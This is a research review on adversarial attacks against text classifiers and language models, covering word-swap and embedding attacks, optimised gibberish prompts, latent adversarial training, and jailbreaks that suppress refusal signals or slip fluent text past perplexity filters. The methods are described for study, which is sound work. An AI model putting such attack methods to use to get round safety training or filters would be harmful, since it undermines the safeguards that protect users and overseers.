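By a rough calculation, words are far apart in the embedding space. If the 256 numbers in each embedding were independent with variance 1, two words would typically be about 23 apart (the square root of 512), so a step from one towards the other would have to be longer than 11 to end up nearer the other. The standard form of adversarial training for text, which Miyato and colleagues introduced, adds worst-case steps to the embeddings, and Barham and Feizi used steps of length 5. They report that in all the methods they compared, the altered embeddings tended to stay closer to the original word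 than to any other. Rounding each one to the nearest word would therefore give back the original text, and experimenters would have no changed text to show a human judge.

An attacker who needs real text has to swap characters or words, and someone has to decide which swaps count as harmless. Readers can see character swaps but can usually still understand the text. In one attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech". People sorted the attacked items into topics almost as well as the originals, with a median accuracy of 85.71% on the attacked items and 87.49% on the originals.

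Word swaps are harder to limit. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "bad" reverses a review, so the classifier should change its answer. When they allowed only swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, they found just 41 successful attacks, on 2% of the test sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, "good" became "terrific" in an otherwise scathing review.

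Another option is to list the permitted substitutes for the word at each position, as *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) does in its threat model. Such a list reflects far more human judgement than a pixel limit does. A list that permits "terrific" for "good" but excludes "bad" already captures part of what "positive" means. If a model trained to withstand these substitutions had readable gradients, some of that readability might have come from the list.

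The lists also contain mistakes. One attack on a review that called a film "a treat" replaced "treat" with "cure", which is a synonym only in medicine. Crowd workers in *BERT is Robust!* (2021) judged the swaps made by several published attacks and tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposed counting an attack only if people on average at least "agree" that the meaning is the same.

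People don't do much better when they choose the words themselves. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human-written word swaps fooled a sentiment classifier about half the time, but independent readers found the intended sentiment in only 58% of the texts that fooled it. The problem persists in *LBA* (2026), which used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to label film reviews altered by five attack methods. GPT-4o's labels matched the originals for 61% to 66% of the altered reviews, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording text without changing its meaning, also relies on an automatic judge, and the share of rewordings that pass depends heavily on the type of change.

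### Three ways for an attack to make sense

An attack text can be sensible because it is fluent, because it is about the relevant subject, or because it changes the answer a human would judge correct. These properties can occur separately. Suppose each text in the table makes a sentiment classifier switch from "positive" to "negative" on the review "a good film".

| Altered text | Fluent | About a film | A reader's verdict on the film |
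|---|---|---|---|
| a good Tuesday | Yes | No | None |
| good film actor screen | No | Yes | Still positive |
| a fairly good film | Yes | Yes | Still positive |
| film bad bad | No | Yes | Negative |
| a bad film | Yes | Yes | Negative |

When Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network to push a picture of a frog towards "dog", many people said it showed a dog. A text classifier would match this result only if the edits that move it to "negative" also lead readers to judge the text negative.

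Fluency in text corresponds to realism in a picture, and realism can come from something other than the network being tested. Reznik and colleagues found pictures on which people and robust networks disagreed, but those pictures looked like objects because an image generator had made them. Similarly, an attacker can use a language model to write or filter the candidate texts. Their fluency then reflects that model and shows little about the classifier under attack.

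Words about the right subject come closer to alignment, but they are still not enough. A classifier that turns negative at the word "actor" has probably learned that the word is common in bad reviews. A reader would recognise it as a film word but wouldn't accept it as a reason for the answer. Similarly, people would recognise the blue sky that one network associated with horses, but not as a reason to see a horse. The text "film bad bad" should count as a success despite its grammar, just as Kaur and colleagues' synthesised solar dishes still looked like solar dishes even though they overlapped incoherently.

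This standard conflicts with the usual definition of an adversarial example, which requires that the right answer stay the same. If an attack changes a review to "a bad film", a classifier that calls it negative has made no mistake. Researchers who design text attacks therefore treat such cases as failures, so evidence for aligned attacks is most likely to be among the examples they reject.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports human ratings of a sample of its attack texts, 96% of which targeted an adversarially trained version of the language model RoBERTa. The judges decided that 63% changed the original meaning, 30% were nonsense and only 7% preserved the meaning. The 63% is weak evidence that fooling a robust model requires changing the meaning, because the attack took its replacements from another language model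 that often proposes antonyms, and much of the change may come from that model. The judges also rated whether the meaning had changed, not whether the correct label had, and the evaluation included no comparable set of attacks on an ordinary classifier.

The standard also assumes that the task has a right answer. Sentiment classification does, at least for most reviews, but a story has no single correct continuation.

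### Early studies of text classifiers

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups studied gradients and robustness in text classifiers much smaller than current language models. Their results are mostly of historical interest, but they show which parts of the idea researchers have measured.

Barham and Feizi tried to make embedding attacks readable by restricting their direction. Their method computes the worst-case step for each word in an IMDB film review and finds which of the word's 15 nearest neighbours lies closest to that direction. It keeps only the part of the step that points towards this neighbour, then discards the smallest 75% of the steps, so that most words stay as they are. Each remaining step can be read simply, for example as "good, moved towards great".

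They converted the attacks to words and measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. The original reviews scored 117.93, reviews attacked with unrestricted steps 122.53, and those attacked with the new method's restricted steps 119.02. Adversarial training gave 93.54% accuracy on unaltered reviews with restricted steps and 93.58% with unrestricted steps, compared with 92.69% for training without attacks.

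The steps in this experiment are readable because the method allows only steps towards real words. Measuring how much of the gradient already pointed towards those words would have been more informative. Fifteen directions span at most 15 of the 256 dimensions, so a random gradient would have about 6% of its squared length in that span. A higher share in robust classifiers would be a sign of alignment, but Barham and Feizi did not report it.

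Other studies measured where the gradient is large rather than which way it points. Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, trained classifiers to decide whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing. Professional editors had already corrected these sentences, so the misspelled or deleted words showed what a person had objected to. The gradient-based score for a word was the sum over its tokens t of

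∇ₑ₍ₜ₎f · e(t)

where f is the classifier's output and e(t) the token's embedding. They ranked the words by this score, by its absolute value, and by attention, the weight the network gives each word when it combines information from the sentence. Agreement with the editors is 1 if the words they objected to always rank highest.

| Model and type of edit | Attention | Absolute gradient score | Signed gradient score |
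|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, spelling | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.407 |
| RoBERTa, spelling | 0.834 | 0.675 | 0.310 |
| RoBERTa, deleted text | 0.598 | 0.321 | 0.168 |

None of these models had adversarial training, yet the size of their gradients often identified the misspelled word. Ordinary image classifiers' gradients look like static, but a map of word importance always highlights words, and readers can easily think of a reason a word might matter. Readability is therefore a weaker test for text than for images. Changing a text so that a reader reverses their verdict requires both locating the important word and knowing the direction of its effect. The signed score did much worse than its absolute value, which suggests that these gradients were better at locating the word than at indicating the direction.

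Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, used adversarial training on older recurrent networks and ten datasets. They perturbed either the embeddings or the attention scores, and measured how well attention correlated with gradient-based word importance. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the correlation was 0.652 with ordinary training, 0.647 with perturbed embeddings and 0.876 with the best method of perturbing attention. Random perturbations of attention lowered it to 0.531. On IMDB, perturbing the embeddings raised the correlation from 0.788 to 0.838. The study did not compare either measure with words chosen by people, so the two could agree with each other and still not match human judgment.

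*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) is the clearest test of whether robustness improves explanations. Chen and Ji trained four kinds of network on four datasets of film reviews, news items and questions, using Textfooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms. They explained each answer with integrated gradients, which add up a word's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text. They scored how similar the word rankings were before and after an attack, with 1 meaning identical rankings.

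Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in all 16 combinations of network and dataset. The stability of the explanations rose in eight, fell in five, and stayed the same in three. For BERT on IMDB, accuracy under attack rose from 3.84% to 23.28%, while stability fell from 0.38 to 0.34. In another case, an adversarially trained network gave the right answer whether the review used "treat" or "cure", but the most important word for its prediction was "treat" in the first version and "is" in the second.

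Chen and Ji's method, FLAT, also trains the network to give a word and its substitute similar importance. For BERT on IMDB, it raised accuracy under attack to 28.35% and stability to 0.46. These gains show that stable explanations and robustness can improve together when training rewards both. However, a stable explanation may not resemble a human one, since a network that always relied on the word "the" would get a perfect stability score.

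Training on the words that people consider important does not reliably help either. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) studied models that first select part of a text and then answer using only that part. The attack added a distracting sentence, such as one about horrible tea in a favourable beer review. Under the strongest version, these models often lost less than 10% of their performance, compared with 11% to 27% for models that used the whole text. But training them to select the same passages as people made the losses 4 to 10 points larger. For images, by contrast, Linsley and colleagues found that training on human importance maps made networks harder to fool.

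The objection that one can alter gradients without altering answers also applies to text. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) merged a text classifier with a second network designed to give misleading gradients. The merged model's gradients highlighted either the first word of the input or words such as "the". Integrated gradients were harder to manipulate. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) found that replacing a few words in the input can also change which words an explanation highlights.

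### Training gradients to name words

Recent studies compare explanations with human judgements more often than they test the effect of robustness. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) found the same order as Stevens and Su on one hate-speech dataset, where attention was the best match for the words people had marked, ahead of integrated gradients. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) reports that adversarial feedback moves attention towards words people consider important, such as "Liverpool" in a sports story, but this result is also about attention.

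The term "adversarial" can mislead here. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), ADV-RoBERTa's explanations matched human ones better than ordinary RoBERTa's did, but its adversarial training was meant to make it fairer to demographic groups, not to help it withstand altered text.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why robust image classifiers' gradients concentrate on few pixels. Training against attacks that can change each pixel by a limited amount acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and such penalties push many entries to zero. The same reasoning should apply to text if the attacker can move each word's embedding by up to ε. To first order, the loss can then rise by up to ε times the sum of the lengths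 of the words' gradients, so robust training should leave fewer words with large gradients. This sparsity would not determine which replacement words the remaining gradients point toward.

In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) make the most direct attempt to carry aligned gradients over to text. They first adapted the method of Ganz and colleagues to Amazon reviews, using 12 classes that each combined one of four languages with a rating of one, three or five stars. The classifier worked on a summary vector of each review from DistilBERT, a small language model that they left unchanged. They trained the classifier so that its gradient for each class pointed from the review's vector towards that of a random review in the class. The extra training raised accuracy under one standard attack from 36.5% to 48.1%, and also improved it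 in the other four attack settings.

This parallels the image result in which one arbitrary picture per class was a good enough reference. But the gradient and its targets were vectors inside a network, so the experiment doesn't show that the gradient pointed toward any particular words.

Gabrielli and colleagues explain that the method can't be applied directly to a model that predicts the next token, because every token in the vocabulary would be a class, which can mean hundreds of thousands of reference directions at each position. A single token also carries too little information on its own, like a single pixel. They therefore trained small language models on simple children's stories so that the gradient at a position would identify the token there. In one version, the program subtracts the gradient from the token's embedding and passes the result through the layer that normally predicts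 the next token.

The researchers attacked the models with an automatic search for an opening that would make a chosen continuation likely. The search succeeded 95.9% of the time against the ordinary model and 82.8% against this version. The openings that succeeded against this version were still gibberish, with a perplexity of about 10,900, compared with 17,300 for the ordinary model and 45 for real openings. Another version reduced the success rate to 0.8%, which the researchers say needs further investigation. Because the attack relies on gradients, that version's training may only have made the gradients useless for searching.

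The training also did little to make the gradients more informative. When the researchers used gradients to reconstruct a missing opening from the text that followed, they recovered 22.5% of its distinct tokens with the model trained this way and 20.9% with the ordinary model. They placed the correct token in the correct position 2.5% of the time with the first model and 2.4% with the second. The gain in robustness therefore probably did not depend on gradients that pointed to the right words much more often.

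### Perturbing activations instead of words

Latent adversarial training avoids the problem of discrete text by attacking the network's internal activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into a first part f, which turns the input x into activations, and a second part g, which turns those activations into an answer. The training objective is

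min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

This is the usual formula for adversarial training, with δ moved from the input to a hidden layer because deeper layers represent information more abstractly. An attack there might activate a fault directly, even if nobody can find the text that would trigger it.

Researchers trained a 24-layer language model to recognise descriptions of people being injured, using data from *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They compared perturbing the model's third layer during training with perturbing its embeddings. Neither method used altered text in training, and the test included attacks that people wrote by hand. Across the range of trade-offs between robustness and ordinary performance, perturbing the third layer gave a 1.1% greater improvement than perturbing the embeddings. For an ImageNet classifier tested on unfamiliar kinds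 of attack, perturbing a hidden layer had a 68% advantage over ordinary adversarial training.

Casper and colleagues used the perturbations to train and test models, and did not investigate what the perturbations represented. Some may not represent any possible text. The researchers limited each perturbed activation to the range found in the current batch of examples, to keep the attack out of irrelevant regions, but even if each activation is normal on its own, there might be no sentence that produces the combination.

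Researchers could try to interpret a perturbation by passing it through the layer that predicts words, or by using a sparse autoencoder to estimate which features it changes. If the perturbation that most reliably made the classifier output "no injury" corresponded to an idea such as "the gun was a toy", it would resemble an image attack that changes what people see. But the interpretation would depend on the tool, whereas people can judge an altered photograph directly.

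## What optimised text looks like and whether robustness makes it more sensible

An optimised prompt is text that an automatic search has found to produce a chosen response from a language model. Unlike a perturbed activation, it consists of real tokens, so people can try to read it. The best evidence about such text comes from harmless tasks that models don't normally refuse, such as completing a fact or continuing a sentence.

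### Nonsense that retrieves facts

Prompts that read as nonsense can work better than sensible ones. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared the two by testing the factual knowledge of two small language models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. Each question combines a subject with a template that expresses a relation, and the model is right if it gives the correct completion the highest probability. To ask which continent a place is in, a person might write the place's name followed by "belongs to the continent of". An automated search found that putting "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the name worked better.

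Across 24 relations, OPT-1.3b gave the right answer 28.8% of the time with templates written by people and 46.1% with five-token templates from the search. Accuracy rose to 58.0% when the search could use any five vectors as input, including ones that match no token. The machine-made text was far less predictable to the model than the human templates, with a perplexity of about 30,300 compared with 400.

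The comparison somewhat favours the optimised templates, because the search could adjust each one to as many as a thousand known facts, whereas the human templates were general paraphrases. An adjusted template can convey what kind of answer the test expects, or even a likely answer, and the example above contains the name of a continent. The effectiveness of nonsense templates therefore doesn't mean that models understand nonsense better than English. When the researchers ran the same searches on networks with random weights, the five-token templates almost never produced a right answer, so the effect does depend on what a model has learned in training.

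They also recorded which internal units each template activated. The overlap (on a scale from 0 to 100) was 33 to 66 between templates of the same kind and 13 to 26 between templates of different kinds. The units most typical of human templates responded to ordinary words, including function words and inflected verbs, while those most typical of machine-made templates responded more to code fragments and unusual characters. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural text.

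The evidence about individual units is limited because only six units in OPT-1.3b met the criteria for being typical of human templates, and only four met those for five-token machine templates. Those four also responded to more regular words than their counterparts in the smaller model, and overlap between the kinds of template tended to be higher. The difference may therefore shrink as models grow.

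### Order within the gibberish

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tried a harder search, for 20 tokens that make a chat model reproduce a particular sentence word for word. The search succeeded for 66% of 200 Wikipedia sentences with Vicuna-7B and 40% with LLaMA2-7B, but for fewer than 3% of strings of random tokens. It seems to work best when the model is already likely to produce the target. A test on a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books fits this pattern. The search succeeded for 36% of 60 sentences about the books with that version, compared with 66% with the original model.

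In LLaMA2-7B, successful gibberish prompts made the target sentences more probable than an explicit request to repeat them did, but in Vicuna-7B the explicit request usually worked better.

LLaMA2-7B rated the gibberish as improbable as random tokens, but the gibberish did have some structure. Cherepanova and Zou measured how unpredictable each token is given the one before it, and obtained 12.06 for natural prompts, 13.08 for the gibberish and 13.35 for random tokens. By this measure, the gibberish was about a fifth of the way from random to natural text. Only about 2 of its 20 tokens came from the target sentence. But prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although none of those sentences did, and prompts for news headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". A person who wanted a model to produce an encyclopaedia entry might well mention Wikipedia too.

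The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of them fail, and removing the punctuation made 97% fail. People can usually understand a sentence without its punctuation, so the models are responding at least partly to something other than meaning in the ordinary sense.

Some optimised text nevertheless works on models that weren't used in the search. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) define an "evil twin" as an unintelligible prompt that makes a model behave much as a given natural prompt does, and they found that these twins transfer between models. Evil twins roughly correspond to Feather and colleagues' metamers, but the search for a twin matches only the model's output, not its internal responses. Text that transfers can't depend only on one model's peculiarities, although models with similar designs and training data may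 share some of them.

### Meaning that survives scrambling

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) makes the strongest case that such text carries meaning. Duan, Zhao and colleagues searched for strings from which two models could reconstruct a given natural passage, then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, along with questions in plain English. Some questions were about invented entities, so that no model could answer from memory. The others came from 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems.

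With the strings, the five models recovered 82.0% of their normal accuracy on the invented facts and 61.6% on the arithmetic. These figures need a baseline, because each search starts with the original passage's words in random order, with exclamation marks inserted. The table gives the models' average accuracy, including on this starting text.

| Text given to the models | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
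|---|---|---|
| Natural passage | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised string | 80% | 54% |

The shuffled words alone recovered about 55% of normal accuracy on the facts and 30% on the arithmetic. So about two thirds of the recovery on the facts, and half on the arithmetic, was available before the search began. The search added the rest, a substantial gain, especially for problems that depend on who has how many of each item.

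The strings also look less strange. For a sentence about a company's share price rising by 20% last week, the string contained "stock", "price", "20%", "last" and the company's name, mixed with pieces of code and German. A patient reader could probably guess the subject, but not that the price had risen, because "increased" was missing. When Duan and colleagues barred the search from using the original words, the strings worked much less well.

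To find out how models use the strings, the researchers deleted one token at a time and measured the change in a model's final internal response. The tokens that mattered most tended to also occur in the natural passage. After the model had processed the question, its internal response to a string became more like its response to the natural passage. This suggests the question helps the model work out how the words fit together, much as it might help a person.

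Models can also learn from such text. Duan and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on a thousand instructions in optimised form, paired with normal answers. The model then averaged 74.8% on a set of standard tests, against 76.0% after training on the natural instructions and 62.7% after training on random tokens. The comparison with random tokens matters most because a model can learn a good deal about how to answer from the answers alone.

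### What each token contributes

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analysed optimised prompts token by token. They had Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model, continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that would produce exactly the same continuations. They studied 208 of these prompts and repeated the main experiments on five other models.

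In 73.2% of the prompts, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation. The search has to fill ten places even when fewer tokens would produce the same continuation, so some tokens are probably padding. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar items made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained. Some of the tokens that make the prompts look bizarre therefore have no effect on the continuation.

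The last token of a prompt was almost impossible to delete or replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the prompts never occurred in the model's training text, but the pair formed by a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was typically about as common there as pairs of neighbouring tokens in real prose.

The researchers then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. Some tokens, which they call fillers, had hundreds of unrelated substitutes that worked. Keywords had only a few, often with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Changing a keyword sometimes changed the continuation in the way a reader would expect. For example, the model wrote about the largest city in Arizona after a jumble of tokens that included "Phoenix", and about the largest city in Canada when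 "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix".

The systematic evidence for this behaviour is weaker than the example. Among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

The four researchers could also tell to some extent which tokens mattered. The tokens they marked as looking important had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But the researchers had seen the continuation and knew what such prompts are like, so this doesn't show that an ordinary reader could predict what a prompt will do.

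Natural passages gave a similar result. On average, the researchers could delete 61% of their tokens without changing the continuation, often leaving telegram-like text. The model can continue a passage as it normally would without grammatical text, so a search that optimises only for the continuation does not favour grammatical text.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found a similar pattern in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Nouns were the most common kind of token in optimised prompts, and the most influential token was most often a punctuation mark. Natural prompts also depended heavily on nouns and punctuation, but the optimised prompts contained tokens that were rarer in the training data. The researchers suggest that these rarer tokens may give the search a stronger signal because the models have had little training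 on them.

A simple classifier could tell optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, using only a few of a model's activations. This doesn't show that the model uses different concepts for them, because a detector of rare tokens might do just as well. The researchers expected optimised prompts to depend more on the activations that distinguish the two kinds, but in most layers, switching those activations off impaired both kinds about equally.

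They also found that the model's predictions for an optimised prompt and its natural twin became much more similar in the last few layers. Some convergence was unavoidable, because the search had selected prompts that produced similar output.

### Alien concepts or another route to ordinary ones

If language models relied on concepts that people lack, an optimised prompt could work without any recognisable content, as the faint changes in Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled pictures did. If the prompt only activates ordinary concepts through unusual text, recognisable words should account for much of its effect, and it should still work when related words replace them.

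The evidence mostly supports the view that optimised text leads a model to the same idea as ordinary text by an unusual route. The strings that Duan and colleagues made worked much less well without the original words, and the keywords that Rakotonirina and colleagues found often had substitutes with related meanings. Even the gibberish that reproduced Wikipedia sentences often contained the name of its source. The low overlap in activations that Kervadec and colleagues measured is compatible with this view, because a model can process two inputs differently and still reach the same idea.

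Some of the effect still has no human counterpart. People wouldn't expect a missing bracket to stop a prompt from working, or a fragment of code to help retrieve a fact. A model that responds in the same way to a sentence and to an unreadable jumble has invariances that people lack, even if it represents Phoenix as a city in Arizona in both cases. Optimised prompts are therefore better evidence for shared content than for shared invariances. The searches all used models of at most 13 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the much larger models now in use.

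### Fluency that comes from the search

A search can be made to produce more readable text by rewarding fluency. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, did this for feature visualisation, which looks for inputs that strongly activate some part of a network. For a prompt t and a feature f, their search maximises

f(t) − λ · H(t)

where H(t) is the average surprise of each token, as judged by a language model from the tokens before it. With λ at zero, only the feature counts and the result is gibberish, because fluent text is a tiny part of all possible text. A larger λ gives more ordinary text but usually a weaker activation. No single value suits every feature, so the program improves eight prompts at once with values from 0.1 to 10 and lets the user choose.

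In one test, the search was for 12-token prompts that would make Pythia-12B predict "dog" without containing the word. The most fluent prompt, with a perplexity of 72, did not quite make "dog" the most likely next token. A prompt that began "canine not running is shown by" did, with a perplexity of 208. The most effective prompt had a perplexity of 18,840 and was mostly gibberish, but it also began with "canine".

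The readable versions are readable because of the fluency term, which can even come from a different model. Thompson and colleagues found the results easier to understand when a larger model judged fluency. *ContextBench* (2025) adds a language model that suggests variations of the candidates and rewrites the text around the most important tokens. *ADAPT* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which more fluent prompts activate a feature more weakly.

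These searches can still reveal something about a model's concepts. One unit in Pythia-12B responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish word "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Almost everything that activated it above 5 related to examples. But it responded even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which people rarely write, and many unrelated prompts activated it more weakly. The unit seems to match a human concept fairly well in typical cases, but not when its activation is very strong or weak.

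### Whether attacks on more robust models make more sense

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something it was trained to refuse. If robustness had the same effect on language models as on image classifiers, jailbreaks that work on more robust models should make more sense to people. No study appears to have tested this directly by comparing how readable attacks are, or how much meaning people find in them, across language models of differing robustness.

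The closest evidence comes from the small story models of Gabrielli and colleagues, whose gradients had to identify tokens in the input. The table compares all six versions with the ordinary model under the same attack. The versions differ in which tokens the gradient had to identify and in whether the program used the gradient alone or subtracted it from the token's embedding. Separate language models measured the perplexity of the successful attack openings and their similarity in meaning to the real openings (maximum 1).

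| What the gradient had to identify | Attack success | Perplexity of attack | Similarity to real opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary model) | 95.9% | 17,344 | 0.13 |
| First token, after subtraction | 89.3% | 12,345 | 0.13 |
| Every token, gradient alone | 88.1% | 8,322 | 0.18 |
| Masked tokens, after subtraction | 85.5% | 10,611 | 0.13 |
| First token, gradient alone | 85.0% | 9,431 | 0.16 |
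| Every token, after subtraction | 82.8% | 10,929 | 0.15 |
| Masked tokens, gradient alone | 0.8% | 11,817 | 0.11 |

All six versions were harder to attack than the ordinary model, and the successful attacks on them had lower perplexity, in one case less than half that of attacks on the ordinary model. But perplexity grows exponentially with the average surprise per token. Measured in surprise, the largest improvement closes only about an eighth of the gap between attacks on the ordinary model and the real openings, whose perplexity was about 44.

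Among the six versions, attacks on the more robust ones did not produce more sensible text. The version that was hardest to attack had the openings least similar to the real ones, although very few attacks on it succeeded, so there was little to measure. In every version, the successful nonsense openings made the continuation more likely, on average, than the real openings did. In five of the six, this advantage was smaller than in the ordinary model, so their training may have made real text somewhat more competitive without making the attacks readable.

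This is weak evidence in either direction. The models had three hidden layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, and no people judged the openings. The models were also trained to have informative gradients, so the results may not apply to models that became robust in other ways.

A comparison of ordinary and robust models would have to use the same search on both, because the search method also affects how readable the altered text is. Otherwise, a study could easily mistake a difference between searches for a difference between models. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people rated the clarity of texts altered by older word-swap attacks at 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.44 for the originals. The averages for individual attack methods ranged from 2.26 to 3.06, a spread almost as large as the gap between altered and original texts. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness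 and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) likewise reports that changes guided by gradients tend to read as nonsense, while those guided by a language model read much better and still succeed.

### Why a readable jailbreak proves little

Many jailbreaks are readable because people wrote them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) lists prompts from public communities and everyday use as one family of attacks, alongside attacks produced by automatic searches. If a defence stops the automatic attacks but not the human-written ones, the average successful attack becomes more readable even if the model's concepts stay the same.

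Filters have a similar effect. Some defences block text with very high perplexity, and Gabrielli and colleagues note that newer attacks are designed to produce fluent text that passes them. A system that is robust because of such a filter will therefore fail mostly on fluent text, even though the model behind the filter may be as sensitive to gibberish as before.

Unreadable attacks still work, however. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that both readable and unreadable attacks are among the most effective against recent models, including some with safety training. The same model can thus be vulnerable to strong attacks of both kinds, so an example of either kind is weak evidence of which changes affect the model most.

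### Failures of concept and failures of policy

Jailbreaks are also harder to interpret as evidence about concepts than image classification errors are. When an image classifier labels a truck as a car, the label is its classification. A chat model that complies with a request people would consider harmful may have failed to recognise the harm, which is a failure of its concept, or it may have recognised the harm and complied anyway, which is a failure of its policy. People can fail in the second way too, for example when they give in to pressure to do something they know is wrong.

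Studies of models' internal activity suggest that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports two directions in this activity. Pushing the activity along one can lead models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the other tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement. The paper adds that a model may judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

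Jailbreaks can exploit this separation. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some successful attacks suppress only refusal and leave the harmfulness signal intact. Others suppress the harmfulness signal as the model reads the request, but the signal returns as the model writes. The first kind looks like a failure of policy. The second is harder to classify, because the model misses the harm at first but evidently has some way to detect it.

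These signals are imperfect measures of a concept. Chua and colleagues obtained the harmfulness direction by subtracting a model's average response to 300 harmless prompts from its average response to 300 harmful ones, so the direction may partly reflect differences in topic or wording between the two sets. A signal that returns while the model is writing may also be caused by the harmful text it has just produced, which is easier to recognise than a disguised request.

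Their defence shows that a model can become more robust without learning a new concept. It trains the model to produce the signals for harmfulness and refusal together, both when reading and when writing. For Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack to about a fifth. The training also strengthens the harmfulness signal, so it does more than repair the policy. But much of the gain could come from a better link between recognising harm and refusing, which would not bring the model's idea of harm closer to people's.

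The distinction also limits what unreadable jailbreaks can show about a model's concepts. A meaningless string that only weakens refusal reveals an odd sensitivity in the model, but may leave its concept of harm unchanged. *Between the Bars* reports that attack text found with gradients is far from a model's normal input but changes its internal activity in an orderly and understandable way.

### The observation that would count

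Evidence that a model and humans share a concept would have to be more specific. The smallest change that gets a more robust model to accept a request it had refused would also have to make the request acceptable to human judges.

Suppose a model refuses to write an enthusiastic review of a restaurant the user has never visited. If the user instead asks for help turning notes from a real visit into an honest review, people no longer object, and a model that shares their concept of a fake review should agree to help. The model would be right to accept, so this would not be a jailbreak in the usual sense. The corresponding result for pictures is the image of a frog that is altered until both the network and people see a dog.

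Now suppose that a smaller change also works but leaves the review just as false. Whether the change is a few stray tokens or a polite, fluent sentence, people would still object to the request. The model's behaviour therefore differs from their judgement, and fluency doesn't reduce that difference. Robustness would make attacks more sensible in the relevant way if such changes stopped working on more robust models, until the smallest successful change also removed people's objection.

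## How to test readable attacks as a measure of shared concepts

Asking people to judge every successful change would be slow. Measuring how readable the attacks are might be faster. A developer would run an automatic search for attacks on a new model, ask people how readable the resulting texts are, and use their answers to estimate how closely the model's concepts match human ones.

No one appears to have tested this shortcut. For it to be valid, readability would have to predict representational alignment, measured in another way, for models and inputs not used to design the readability measure. It would also have to predict alignment among equally capable models, because a readability score that only tracked capability would add nothing to the standard benchmarks.

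### Measuring similarity without attacks

The most common independent measures compare which things people and models treat as similar. Asking people to rate every pair of concepts soon becomes impractical, since 1,854 concepts form about 1.7 million pairs. Many researchers instead use the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three items and picks the one least like the others, leaving the two they consider most similar. An algorithm then places each concept in a space so that concepts people often pair end up close together.

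Representational similarity analysis compares people and models without matching up the dimensions of their spaces. For 128 concepts, it lists the similarity of all 8,128 pairs once for people and once for the model, then correlates the two lists. Procrustes analysis instead shifts, rotates and resizes the model's arrangement of concepts to fit the human one as closely as possible, and reports

R² = 1 − (squared distance that remains) / (squared spread of the human positions)

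A value of 1 means that the two arrangements have the same shape.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 openly available language models with people on 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car. The human data were derived from the same 4.7 million odd-one-out answers that Muttenthaler and colleagues used for vision networks. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two items was more similar to a third. The researchers asked questions instead of reading the models' internal activity because no one knows which parts of differently built models to compare.

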